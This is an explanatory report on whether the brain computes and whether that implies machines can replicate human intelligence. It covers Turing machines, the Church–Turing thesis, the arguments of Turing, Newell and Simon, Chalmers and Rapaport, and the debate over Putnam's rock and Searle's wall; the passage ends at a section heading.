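# Is the brain a computation, and can human intelligence be replicated in machines?

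## What does it mean to say that the brain computes?

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind literally is a computing system, at least in its central processes, and that in humans the brain does the computing. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, calls it the main paradigm in cognitive science and describes it as a cluster of positions rather than a single theory. In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes speculated that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitably arranged mechanism could perform. The theory took its modern form after 1936, when the English mathematician Alan Turing gave an exact account of what computing is. Based on this theory, many people in artificial intelligence now predict that machines will one day do whatever human minds do.

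Whether that prediction follows depends a good deal on what "computes" means. Here a computation is a process that turns inputs into outputs by following rules that do not depend on the material carrying it out. This definition is easiest to explain by starting with Turing's clerk.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question, such as long division. Logicians in the 1930s called this an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. It has a finite number of exact instructions. It produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could, in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil. It also demands no insight or ingenuity from that person, but this last condition was imprecise because nobody had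 defined insight.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, got round this by asking what a person does while calculating by rote. A "computer" was then a person, often a clerk employed to do sums. The clerk writes symbols on paper, which can be treated as a single strip of squares. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can see only a limited number of squares at once and has only finitely many relevant "states of mind". For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing replaced them with written notes. The clerk could go home after every step and leave a note explaining how to carry on.

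A Turing machine carries out the clerk's procedure without the clerk. It consists only of an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table specifies what the head writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next.

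The table is a finite piece of text, and Turing showed how to code any such table as a string of letters or a whole number. The table of one machine can therefore go on the tape of another. He then designed a single machine, called the universal machine, that takes a coded table as input and does, step by step, whatever the machine with that table would have done. *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Rescorla, 2015) describes it as a "programmable general purpose computer". An ordinary laptop is also a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

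### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result by a different route, also in 1936. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. It is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Turing placed a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". There is still good evidence for the thesis, because several logicians tried to define effective calculation in quite different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover the same class of functions (a function is a rule that pairs each input with an output).

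Most functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine, because there are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers and vastly more functions than that. A famous example is the halting function, which outputs whether a given Turing machine will eventually stop.

The Church–Turing thesis concerns only clerks and Turing machines. It does not rule out another kind of machine that can compute more than a clerk can, as the logician Robin Gandy made explicit in 1980. It also does not imply the physical Church–Turing principle, a separate and much stronger claim that the physicist David Deutsch put forward in 1985. This principle says that a universal machine can simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch noted that a Turing machine, which works in discrete steps, cannot perfectly simulate a system whose quantities vary continuously, so later versions require only simulation to any desired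 accuracy. Whether even the weakened principle is true depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

The thesis also doesn't establish that brains compute. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, criticizes a common inference that the philosopher Jack Copeland had named the Church–Turing fallacy. It runs from the premises that the brain is a mechanism and that Turing machines can compute anything computable to the conclusion that the brain computes, or that a Turing machine can at least simulate it. But the thesis covers only what is computable in the mathematician's sense, so the inference first requires showing that the brain's activity is of that kind. The thesis does imply that if the brain computes, in the ordinary sense of the word, then some Turing machine computes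 the same functions. Only evidence about brains can show whether that condition is met.

### One computation, two materials

The other half of the definition, the independence from material, is easiest to see in a toy. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, uses a machine that tells whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s. A slightly tidied version has two states and this table:

| Current state | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 |
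|---|---|---|
| EVEN | stay in EVEN | go to ODD |
| ODD | stay in ODD | go to EVEN |

The machine starts in EVEN, and its state after the last symbol is the answer.

Suppose a clerk has the string 1011, the table, and a slip of paper that reads EVEN. The first symbol is a 1, so the clerk rubs out EVEN and writes ODD. The next is a 0, so the clerk leaves the slip as it is. The clerk changes it to EVEN for the next 1 and back to ODD for the last 1, which is correct because the string has three 1s.

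An impulse relay can also be used to check whether a string of 1s and 0s has an odd number of 1s. The relay is an electrical switch that flips to its other position with each pulse of current and stays there until the next. A lamp is wired to one of the two positions and starts off. Each 1 sends a pulse, and each 0 is a pause without one. For 1011, the lamp goes on, stays on, goes off and comes on again, and because it is lit at the end, the number of 1s is odd.

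Graphite on paper and the position of a metal contact have next to nothing in common physically. They share the table. As Block puts the point, the nature of such a state is entirely relational: to be in ODD is just to be in the state that a 1 turns into EVEN, that a 0 leaves alone, and so on. Gears and pulleys would do as well, or two people who each look after one state. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different physical materials can realize one and the same state. (They disagree about what it takes for a physical object to count as running a given table.)

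### Four claims that sound alike

"The brain is a computer" covers at least four claims, and people switch between them without noticing.

- A computer can model the brain. This is a claim about what scientists can do, and it says little about how brains work. Most equations in science have no exact solution, so researchers approximate them step by step on computers. They do this for weather, and nobody infers that the clouds are calculating.
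- The brain computes. On this claim the activity of neurons is itself a computation, and that fact explains how people see, remember and reason. It has content only if some things do not compute. Piccinini objects that if every physical process counts as computation, then calling thought a computation explains nothing in particular about thought.
- The brain is a programmable general-purpose computer. This goes further, since the odd-or-even machine computes and nobody can program it to do anything else. Some theorists hoped that universality would explain the flexibility of human intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that the theory does not need the analogy, and that human memory may be far more bounded than a Turing machine's tape. Turing did remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal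 machine. But there the paper supplies the memory, and a person's ability to follow any list of instructions does not show that the brain itself works by loading programs.
- The mind is nothing but computation. If so, carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, whatever the material. This is computational functionalism. Someone can believe that neurons compute and still think that understanding, or feeling pain, takes something more.

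The philosopher John Searle thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, but equally obvious that the mind is not a program. He based the first claim on "Church's thesis", which, as explained above, does not support it. The claim may still be true, but the support for it would have to come from physics and biology.

In this report, the computational theory of mind is the claim that the brain carries out the mind's central processes by computing. Its best-known defenders have often also held the "nothing but" claim, which is partly why people confuse the two.

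### Neurons, octopuses and sentences in the head

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, were the first to apply Turing's notion of computation to the brain. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) starts from the "all-or-none" character of nerve cells. A neuron either fires or does not, which makes it resemble a statement that is either true or false. A neuron that fires only when two others both fire acts as "and", and one that fires when either does acts as "or". McCulloch and Pitts combined such units into networks that behave as logical formulas prescribe. Some of the networks contain loops, where activity can circulate and preserve a trace of the past. The odd-or-even machine would need such a loop, since it has to remember one fact between symbols. This was never a very plausible theory of real neurons, and Piccinini doubts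 that it was plausible even in 1943. Its lasting contribution was the proposal that neural activity is computation and that it explains mental activity.

In a 1967 paper, *The nature of mental states*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) asked what pain is and suggested that it is a functional state: a state defined, like ODD, by a machine table that links it to sensory inputs, behaviour and other states. His tables gave each transition a probability. The rival view held that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam replied that its defenders must then find one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that cannot occur in any creature unable to feel pain. They must do the same for every other mental state, and the theory is false if it fails for even one, such as hunger. He admitted that it might succeed,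 since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, but he thought this unlikely.

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is its causal role, much as anything that mixes fuel and air for an engine is a carburettor. Functionalism doesn't require these roles to be computational, although Putnam's version, machine functionalism, does. Critics have since questioned how far the same mental states could really occur in different materials, and Colombo notes that if they are right, this would count against the computational theory too.

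A table with one entry per mental state has difficulty accounting for beliefs, because there is no obvious limit to how many different things a person can think. It also doesn't explain why anyone who can think that Mary loves John can think that John loves Mary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that the brain contains a language of thought, a system of symbols that combine into sentence-like structures. On this view, thinking is computation over these structures, driven by their form. The proposal also offers an answer to the old puzzle of how the content of a thought can have physical effects. The form of the symbol causes them, as the form of a line of code does in a computer.

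Fodor later lost some of this confidence. By 2001 he held that computation explains mostly perceptual, peripheral processes. In central thinking, any belief may bear on any other, and he saw no prospect of explaining that, computationally or otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as hard to reconcile with the success of rule-based programs at reasoning and problem solving.

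### Symbols or networks

Fodor's theory is the symbolic, or classical, version of the computational theory. The neural-network version, connectionism, replaces sentences in the head with a large number of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength. A learning procedure adjusts the strengths based on experience. Many such networks represent "Mary" by a pattern of activity across many units rather than by a single unit.

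Symbolic models did well at logic and language, while neural networks did well at perception and movement. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks face a dilemma. If a network's representations have parts that recombine like words, the network is just one way of building a symbol system. If they don't, the network can't explain why people who can think one thought can also think closely related thoughts. Some connectionists answered that human thought is less orderly than the dilemma assumes. Others accepted that networks may implement symbols, but argued that how they do so explains further facts about cognition. The dispute has since become more experimental, with researchers directly testing how well modern networks handle symbolic and relational reasoning.

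Both camps hold that the brain computes, but they differ over what the rules apply to. So evidence that the brain doesn't use sentence-like representations, or that it isn't a digital computer, does not refute the computational theory itself. Neurons seem to be partly digital and partly analog, since a spike either happens or does not, but its timing varies continuously.

### Marr's three levels

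The vision scientist David Marr gave the field its usual way of separating such disputes. In his 1982 book, he argued that a full explanation of a computing system covers three levels: what the system does and why that is appropriate in its surroundings, what representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery carries out the algorithm. Marr called the top level "computational", which has confused people ever since, because it concerns the task rather than how the system computes.

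The odd-or-even machine's task is to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This can help catch errors. If a sender always pads a message so that it has an even number of 1s, an odd number on arrival means that something went wrong on the way. The machine's algorithm is to flip between two states, and its machinery is a pencil or a relay. Another machine could do the same task with a different algorithm, by counting all the 1s, dividing the total by two and looking at the remainder.

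The two machines give the same answer to every string, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers alone. A program that behaves like a person may therefore still be a bad explanation of that person. Critics have made the same complaint about Marr's scheme, which does not require proof that the proposed algorithm is the one the brain actually uses. For engineers who want to match what a brain can do, the same fact is helpful because they can use any computation that achieves this, just as the counting machine matches the flipping machine without copying it. They would need to reproduce the brain's own computation only if they wanted to copy the brain.

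## How does the argument run from a computing brain to inevitable machine intelligence?

On 6 June 2025 the University of Toronto gave an honorary doctorate to Ilya Sutskever, a former student who later co-founded OpenAI (Kalvapalle, 2025), the company behind ChatGPT. In his speech, Sutskever gave a "one sentence summary" of why AI will be able to match people: the brain is a biological computer, so why couldn't a digital computer do the same things? According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he said AI "could" do anything he or his listeners can learn. He also said it "will" do everything people can do, in perhaps three, five or ten years.

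Sutskever's question was rhetorical, but it has possible answers. The digital computer might need more memory than anyone can build, people might never find the right program, or governments might forbid the attempt. Any of these could happen even if the brain is a computer, so an argument that machines will replicate human intelligence, not just that they could, needs premises about more than the brain.

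### The premises written out

A full version of the argument needs at least five premises:

1. Intelligence is a computation.
2. A universal machine can run that computation.
3. It can do so with an amount of time, memory and energy that people can have.
4. People can find the program, by working out a theory of intelligence, by copying a brain, or by searching through many candidate programs.
5. People keep trying, and nothing stops them.
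6. So people will build a machine with human intelligence.

This is a reconstruction, and the authors discussed below each lean on some of the steps more than on others.

If neuroscientists established that intelligence is a computation, that would settle step 1. Step 2 would then follow from the Church–Turing thesis, provided the computation is an ordinary one that a clerk could carry out. Nearly all of the work of finding the program would remain if they had shown only that neurons compute, but little would remain if they had also specified the brain's algorithms.

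Discovering that the brain is a computation would only hint at the resources a machine would need. Brains run the computation inside a skull, but a digital computer may need far more resources to imitate what neurons do. The discovery also wouldn't show whether people will keep trying to build such a machine, which depends on money, motives and politics.

| Step | Would a correct computational account supply it? | Later sections that test it |
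|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is a computation | Yes | "When does a physical object count as carrying out a computation?"; "What evidence is there that brains compute?" |
| 2. A universal machine can run it | Yes, with the Church–Turing thesis | "Could the brain do something that no computer can?"; "Would a machine that runs the same computation be intelligent, or only simulate intelligence?" |
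| 3. The resources are within reach | No | "Can a brain be copied into a computer?"; "Can machines reach human intelligence without a theory of the brain?" |
| 4. People can find the program | In part | The two sections just named; "Are living brains too complex to be modelled?"; "Does the brain improve itself, and does it matter for machines?" |
| 5. People keep trying and nothing stops them | No | "Does the computational view say when it will happen?"; "What follows if the brain is a computation, and what does not?" |

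### Turing's imaginable computers

The classic case for thinking machines hardly relies on the premise that the brain computes. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well at this game, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

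Turing used universality to narrow the question. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between a limited number of definite states, like the odd-or-even machine. So instead of considering every possible machine, it is enough to ask whether one digital computer could play the game satisfactorily, given adequate storage, more speed and "an appropriate programme". Universality does not guarantee that the storage and speed will be available or that anyone will find the program.

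It doesn't cover the brain either. Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He answered by comparing the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly which digits such a machine would print when asked for the value of π. But it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 most often, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two apart.

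The digital computer matches the analyser only in giving the right sort of answer, without copying its internal workings. The comparison supports the case for machine intelligence if the fine detail of nerve impulses matters as little to intelligent behaviour as the analyser's last digits matter to its answer. That may be true, but an analogy can't establish it.

Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view, and he spent much of the paper replying to nine objections. His main positive suggestion was to compare the mind to an onion. Each time we explain a mental function mechanically, we strip off a skin and look for the real mind underneath. If we eventually reach a last skin with nothing in it, the whole mind is mechanical. He described such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief", and thought that the only really satisfactory support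 would come from waiting and then playing the imitation game.

### Enough memory and enough time

Turing supported the premise about resources with engineering estimates. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end, thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of it, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9. That is about 125 megabytes, less than a current smartphone holds. The Manchester computer he was using stored about 165,000 binary digits, or 20 kilobytes. He was less worried about speed, since computer parts of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

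These figures may be right or wrong, but they are separate from the claim that a universal machine could do the job in principle. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, illustrates the difference with chess. A diagram of every possible move and reply in noughts and crosses fits on a single sheet of paper. The same kind of diagram exists for chess as a mathematical object, and a player who could consult it would play perfectly, but writing it out would take more space and time than the universe contains. Perfect chess is therefore computable, but no computer will ever play it by this method.

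Computers still play superb chess because their programmers settled for heuristics, which are procedures that solve a slightly different problem whose answer is good enough. Human players are not perfect either. To match people, a machine therefore needs only a program as good as they are, which may take far less computation than an ideal one. Whether it takes little enough to be feasible is disputed, and ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* reports that the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue it does not.

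### Finding the program

In 1975 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, received the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), describes what they called a physical symbol system. This is a machine that holds expressions made of symbols, which are physical patterns, and can create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, or for a process that the machine can then carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to this description.

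Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized further to make it generally intelligent. By general intelligence they meant the same scope of intelligence that people show, within some limits of speed and complexity.

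Newell and Simon compared this to the germ theory of disease, a broad claim that guides research and could turn out to be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing range of tasks that programs could handle, and their evidence for necessity was the success of symbol-based models of human problem solving. They also pointed out that no rival theory was nearly as specific, but neural networks are now a specific rival. According to the academic blog iCog, the need for more brain-like machines counts against the idea that the mind works like a digital computer. But these networks mostly run on digital computers, so their success does little to count against machine intelligence, though it does weaken the claim about which architecture machine intelligence requires.

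The argument for inevitability needs only the sufficiency half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. If that half is correct, iCog says, artificial intelligence is "pretty much inevitable", and only the ingenuity of programmers stands in the way. But sufficiency means only that a right way to organize the machine exists. Programmers still have to find it, which could be the hardest part, and they may not be ingenious enough. Newell and Simon made a similar point in the second half of the lecture, on search, where they observed that knowing how to test a solution does not mean knowing how to construct one. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognize checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that directly produces winning moves. The imitation game is also a test, and it gives no instructions for building a machine that passes.

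Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict its output for a new number. He wanted to show that people can fail to find the laws behind a piece of behaviour even when those laws exist. The example also shows that watching what a system does may not reveal its program, even if the system is very simple.

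Turing proposed building a simple machine that could learn and then educating it like a child, rather than having people write the program for intelligence line by line. He calculated that sixty programmers working at his own pace of about a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

### Copying and searching

People could also get the program by copying it. This is the idea behind the emulation argument in Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers. Slightly reworded, it runs:

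- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
- (iii) An emulated brain would amount to AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. An emulation simulates the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The third premise follows almost by definition, because in this argument he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour.

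The first premise is weaker than the computational theory of mind, because Chalmers counts as a machine any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. A liver is a machine in this sense too. Computing enters with the second premise, that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is close to the weakened physical Church–Turing principle. This claim shows at most that an emulation is possible in principle. To argue that people will be able to make one, he points out that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is a reasonable extrapolation about science and engineering, but someone who is certain that the brain is a machine can still doubt it.

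Copying the brain appeals strongly to anyone worried about finding the program, because it would not require understanding how the brain produces intelligence. It would require measuring the brain's parts in enough detail and then paying for the computing, so much of the difficulty would shift to the instruments and the hardware.

Chalmers also gives an evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He lists two ways to resist this argument: evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could reproduce, or it may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Writing in 2010, he thought direct programming was unlikely to succeed, left open whether machine learning would, and acknowledged that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. Machine learning has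 advanced greatly since then.

### "Absent defeaters"

The words "absent defeaters" in the conclusion of the emulation argument cover all of step 5. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that the research is a bad idea and stop it. He deliberately did not define a defeater as whatever prevents AI, because the conclusion would then be the trivial claim that there will be AI unless something prevents it.

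The clause rests on a general principle that those who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion conditional. Chalmers grants that nothing within AI research can rule out a war or a ban, so anyone who wants to drop the condition has to argue about politics and human motives.

He also notes that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurry. If nobody can ever afford the computers for an emulation, that could count either as a defeater or as never having had the capacity. The distinction makes little difference for his purposes, but it makes some difference to readers who treat the conclusion as a forecast, because the clause about defeaters seems to be about catastrophes but could also cover an ordinary obstacle such as cost.

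### Who has to prove what?

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, asks what it would take to show that AI must fail. He defines AI as the study of whether cognition is computable, and says it succeeds completely if researchers can show that all essential aspects of cognition are computable. Even if researchers never find a program for some part of cognition, only a mathematical or logical proof could show that it is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. The proof that no program computes the halting function is an example.

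Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, uses this against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that machines will never master human conversation. On his reading, they list the very difficult things a machine would have to do, find that no known mathematical method can do them, and conclude that the job is impossible. Their argument lacks the premise that there cannot be any other methods. Before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus, physicists could have reasoned in the same way about the motion of the planets. Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at most, that the job is impossible in practice with current techniques.

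The core of his eleven-step positive argument is that researchers have shown many essential aspects of cognition to be computable, and that AI will fall short only if someone can show that some essential aspect is not. There is no generally accepted argument that any essential aspect is not computable, with the possible exception of what conscious experience feels like. He concludes that there is no reason to believe AI will not succeed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, repeats the conclusion for "scientific (as opposed to practical)" reasons.

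This works well against the claim that machine intelligence is impossible. It gives much less support to the claim that machine intelligence is inevitable, since cognition could be computable without anyone ever finding the program. Rapaport accepts this and says he is not predicting success in our lifetime, "or even before the heat death of the universe".

The lack of a proof that cognition is not computable is only weak evidence that it is. Rapaport himself says that "cognition" is an informal notion, so nobody can give a mathematical proof about it as it stands. Critics would first have to pick out an essential part of cognition and make it precise. If such a proof is this hard even to state, we would expect not to have one yet, whether or not cognition is computable.

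### Possible, feasible, inevitable, soon

The arguments above reach conclusions of different strengths, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

Machine intelligence is possible if nothing in logic or physics rules it out, and the first two steps are enough to show this. It is feasible if people could build it with resources and knowledge within their reach, which also requires the third and fourth steps. Playing perfect chess from a complete diagram of the game, for example, is possible but not feasible. Machine intelligence is inevitable if people will build it whatever happens, which requires the fifth step with no exception for defeaters. The emulation argument allows for defeaters, so its conclusion falls somewhere between feasible and inevitable.

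The premises don't include a date, so claiming that machine intelligence will arrive soon also requires estimates of how fast hardware, knowledge and investment are growing. Chalmers and Sutskever both start from the idea that the brain is a kind of machine, but Chalmers allows for centuries, while Sutskever suggests ten years at most.

Someone who is 90% confident in each of the argument's five premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 59% confident that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The probability of machine intelligence could be higher, because there may be ways to achieve it that don't depend on all five premises.

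### If the brain does not compute

Critics often attack the first step most directly. In *The brain is not a computer*, Olkowski disputes the assumption that the brain is essentially a computer and that replicating the mind in silicon is therefore only a matter of time. She draws on the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms to argue that consciousness arises in the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, and that emotion and body chemistry shape it throughout.

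Even if she is right, and this holds for intelligence as well as consciousness, it does not follow that machines cannot match people. Rapaport distinguishes between what is computable and what the brain computes. The brain might get its results by chemistry, without computing anything, and a computer might get the same results by computing them, much as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

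Chalmers points out that his argument does not require an AI to be a computational system. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If so, engineers might one day build devices that exploit the same processes. These machines would be intelligent but would not be ordinary computers, and today's hardware would be of little use for them. This route would fail if the brain were not a mechanical system of any kind, because it involved nonphysical processes that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

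Without the first step, though, people can't use universality to conclude that an ordinary computer with enough memory and the right program could match human intelligence before anyone has built one that does. They have to find out which human abilities machines can match by building the machines and testing them.

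## When does a physical object count as carrying out a computation?

The claim that intelligence is a computation is only worth debating if some objects do not carry out that computation. So it matters what a physical object has to do to carry out a computation, which philosophers call "implementing" it.

The relay that runs the odd-or-even table looks like an easy case, because if we call one position of its contact EVEN and the other ODD, the contact changes position exactly when the table requires. The simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to Putnam's papers of the 1960s, generalizes from this. On this account, an object implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the object goes from a physical state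 paired with the first to a physical state paired with the second.

This is clear, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it puts no limit on which physical states may share a label.

### Putnam's rock

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the functionalism he had helped found. He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. His main proof covers machines without inputs, which run from state to state. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak 2012) gives a short version of the proof, using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.

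A rock's complete physical state, down to the motion of every atom, keeps changing, partly because light and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it. Putnam argued that the rock therefore never returns to exactly the same state. So over four minutes, the states it passes through in the first minute, r1, do not overlap with those of the second minute, r2, and so on.

| Minute | State of the rock | Label |
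|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A |
| 2 | r2 | B |
| 3 | r3 | A |
| 4 | r4 | B |

We can define a physical state *a*, which the rock is in whenever it is in r1 or r3, and a state *b*, which covers r2 and r4. Over the four minutes the rock goes *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, just as the machine goes A, B, A, B. On the simple mapping account, the rock is running the machine. The same method works for a machine with a thousand states. We divide the rock's history into as many stretches as the run has steps, and label each stretch with the state the machine would be in at that step.

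Many different electrical patterns in different places inside a PC count as the same state, so even ordinary computers depend on some grouping of physical states. Still, grouping r1 with r3 seems illegitimate. Some philosophers require the grouped states to be physically similar. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings, and looks elsewhere for the argument's mistake.

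Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs make implementation harder, because an object such as a rock may lack the right ones. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any object with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. If he is right, there is no fact about which method a device uses. For example, one machine might tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s by flipping between two states, while another counts all the 1s, but any device that gives the right answers would implement both. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, uses sorting to show why this is a problem. Some sorting programs take time proportional to n² for a list of n items, while faster ones take time proportional to n log n. We explain why a laptop sorts slowly by saying that it runs one of the slow programs, but that explanation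 fails if every laptop that sorts runs all of these programs at once.

### Searle's wall

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) reached a similar result with a simpler argument. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time. A typical wall contains more than 10^25 atoms, and he thought that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. If so, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle never produced the pattern, so Putnam's construction is more worrying.

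Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but his deeper claim was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". An object has mass whether or not anyone is around, but a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1. Similarly, we might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but none of them functions as a chair until someone uses it as one. Searle said that even if researchers found a pattern in his brain that matched a running program, it would not be a computation without someone to interpret it. An ordinary computer has a user to do this, but it is unclear who the brain's user would be.

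Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer. Whether the brain computes would then not be a question that brain science could settle, as it can settle whether the heart is a pump. (This argument is separate from his better-known Chinese room, which concerns whether running a program is enough for understanding.)

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping describes only what happened during those few minutes. He argues that an object implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's table in other circumstances.

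The rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have ended up in some state outside both r2 and r4, so being in *a* does not reliably lead to *b*. Such failures are likely if, as Putnam himself assumes, the surroundings keep disturbing the rock. A table also usually has rows that a particular run never uses. Suppose this one has rows for C leading to D and D leading to C. Nothing in the rock corresponded to C during the four minutes, and the mapping does not specify what would have followed if something had. The relay received 1011, but we can say what it would have done with a different input. If the third symbol had been a 0, it would have stayed where it was.

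Putnam reproduced a trace, the list of states that a machine passes through on one run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends only the weaker result that every open system implements the trace of a given automaton over a finite time. Chalmers can accept this. He says that a videotape of his life might go through the right states in the right order but would not be a thinking system.

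He then found that his requirement was too easy to meet. Suppose the rock has a watch strapped to it, with a hand that reliably moves through a series of positions, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. We can label the hand's positions A, B, A, B when the dial is on 1, and C, D, C, D when it is on 2. Every row of the table then holds reliably, including the unused ones. Chalmers answers that machines without inputs are the wrong kind of machine to describe a mind, because they can only go through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy.

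Requiring an object to respond to inputs rules out some trivial implementations, but not all. A watch doesn't respond to 0s and 1s, so it can't implement the odd-or-even machine, but a strip of paper that records the symbols can. We can label the strip ODD when it carries an odd number of 1s and EVEN otherwise. If it reads 1011 and another 1 is added, its label changes from ODD to EVEN, as the machine's table requires, and the labels would follow the table for any other string too. But the person applying the labels, not the strip, has to work out whether the number of 1s is odd. Chalmers writes that for simple automata like this one, "it seems that we are stuck with" such results.

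Chalmers's remedy is to require that the system's state have parts. The state of the odd-or-even machine has no internal structure, whereas a brain has billions of neurons, and what each does next depends on what others are doing. Chalmers describes such systems as combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of values, one for each part. An object implements one of these automata only if each item on the list corresponds to a separate region of the object, and the regions affect one another as the automaton's table requires for every possible combination of values.

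Suppose a machine has three parts, each on or off, and a part is on at the next step only if the other two are on now. A rock divided into three regions does not follow this rule just because someone can label whatever happened in each region to match it. The rule also covers what the left region would do if the middle one were on and the right one off, and the regions of a rock do not influence one another in that way. Having the parts keep records is not a practical solution, because each part would have to record the full state of all three at every step, so the records would triple in length each time. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. An automaton complex enough to describe a mind has far more parts, and the object would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

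Chalmers concedes that these exploding objects are still logically possible, so his definition is not perfect. It may also be too strict, since a computer can move data around its memory without changing the computation. Sprevak adds that a device's separate parts could be different radio frequencies in the same place. He also argues that separate regions are not enough, because each region of a rock is itself an open system to which Putnam's trick applies. But labelling the regions one by one does not make them respond to each other, so it is hard to see how the trick would cover the combinations that never occurred.

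### Does this answer Searle?

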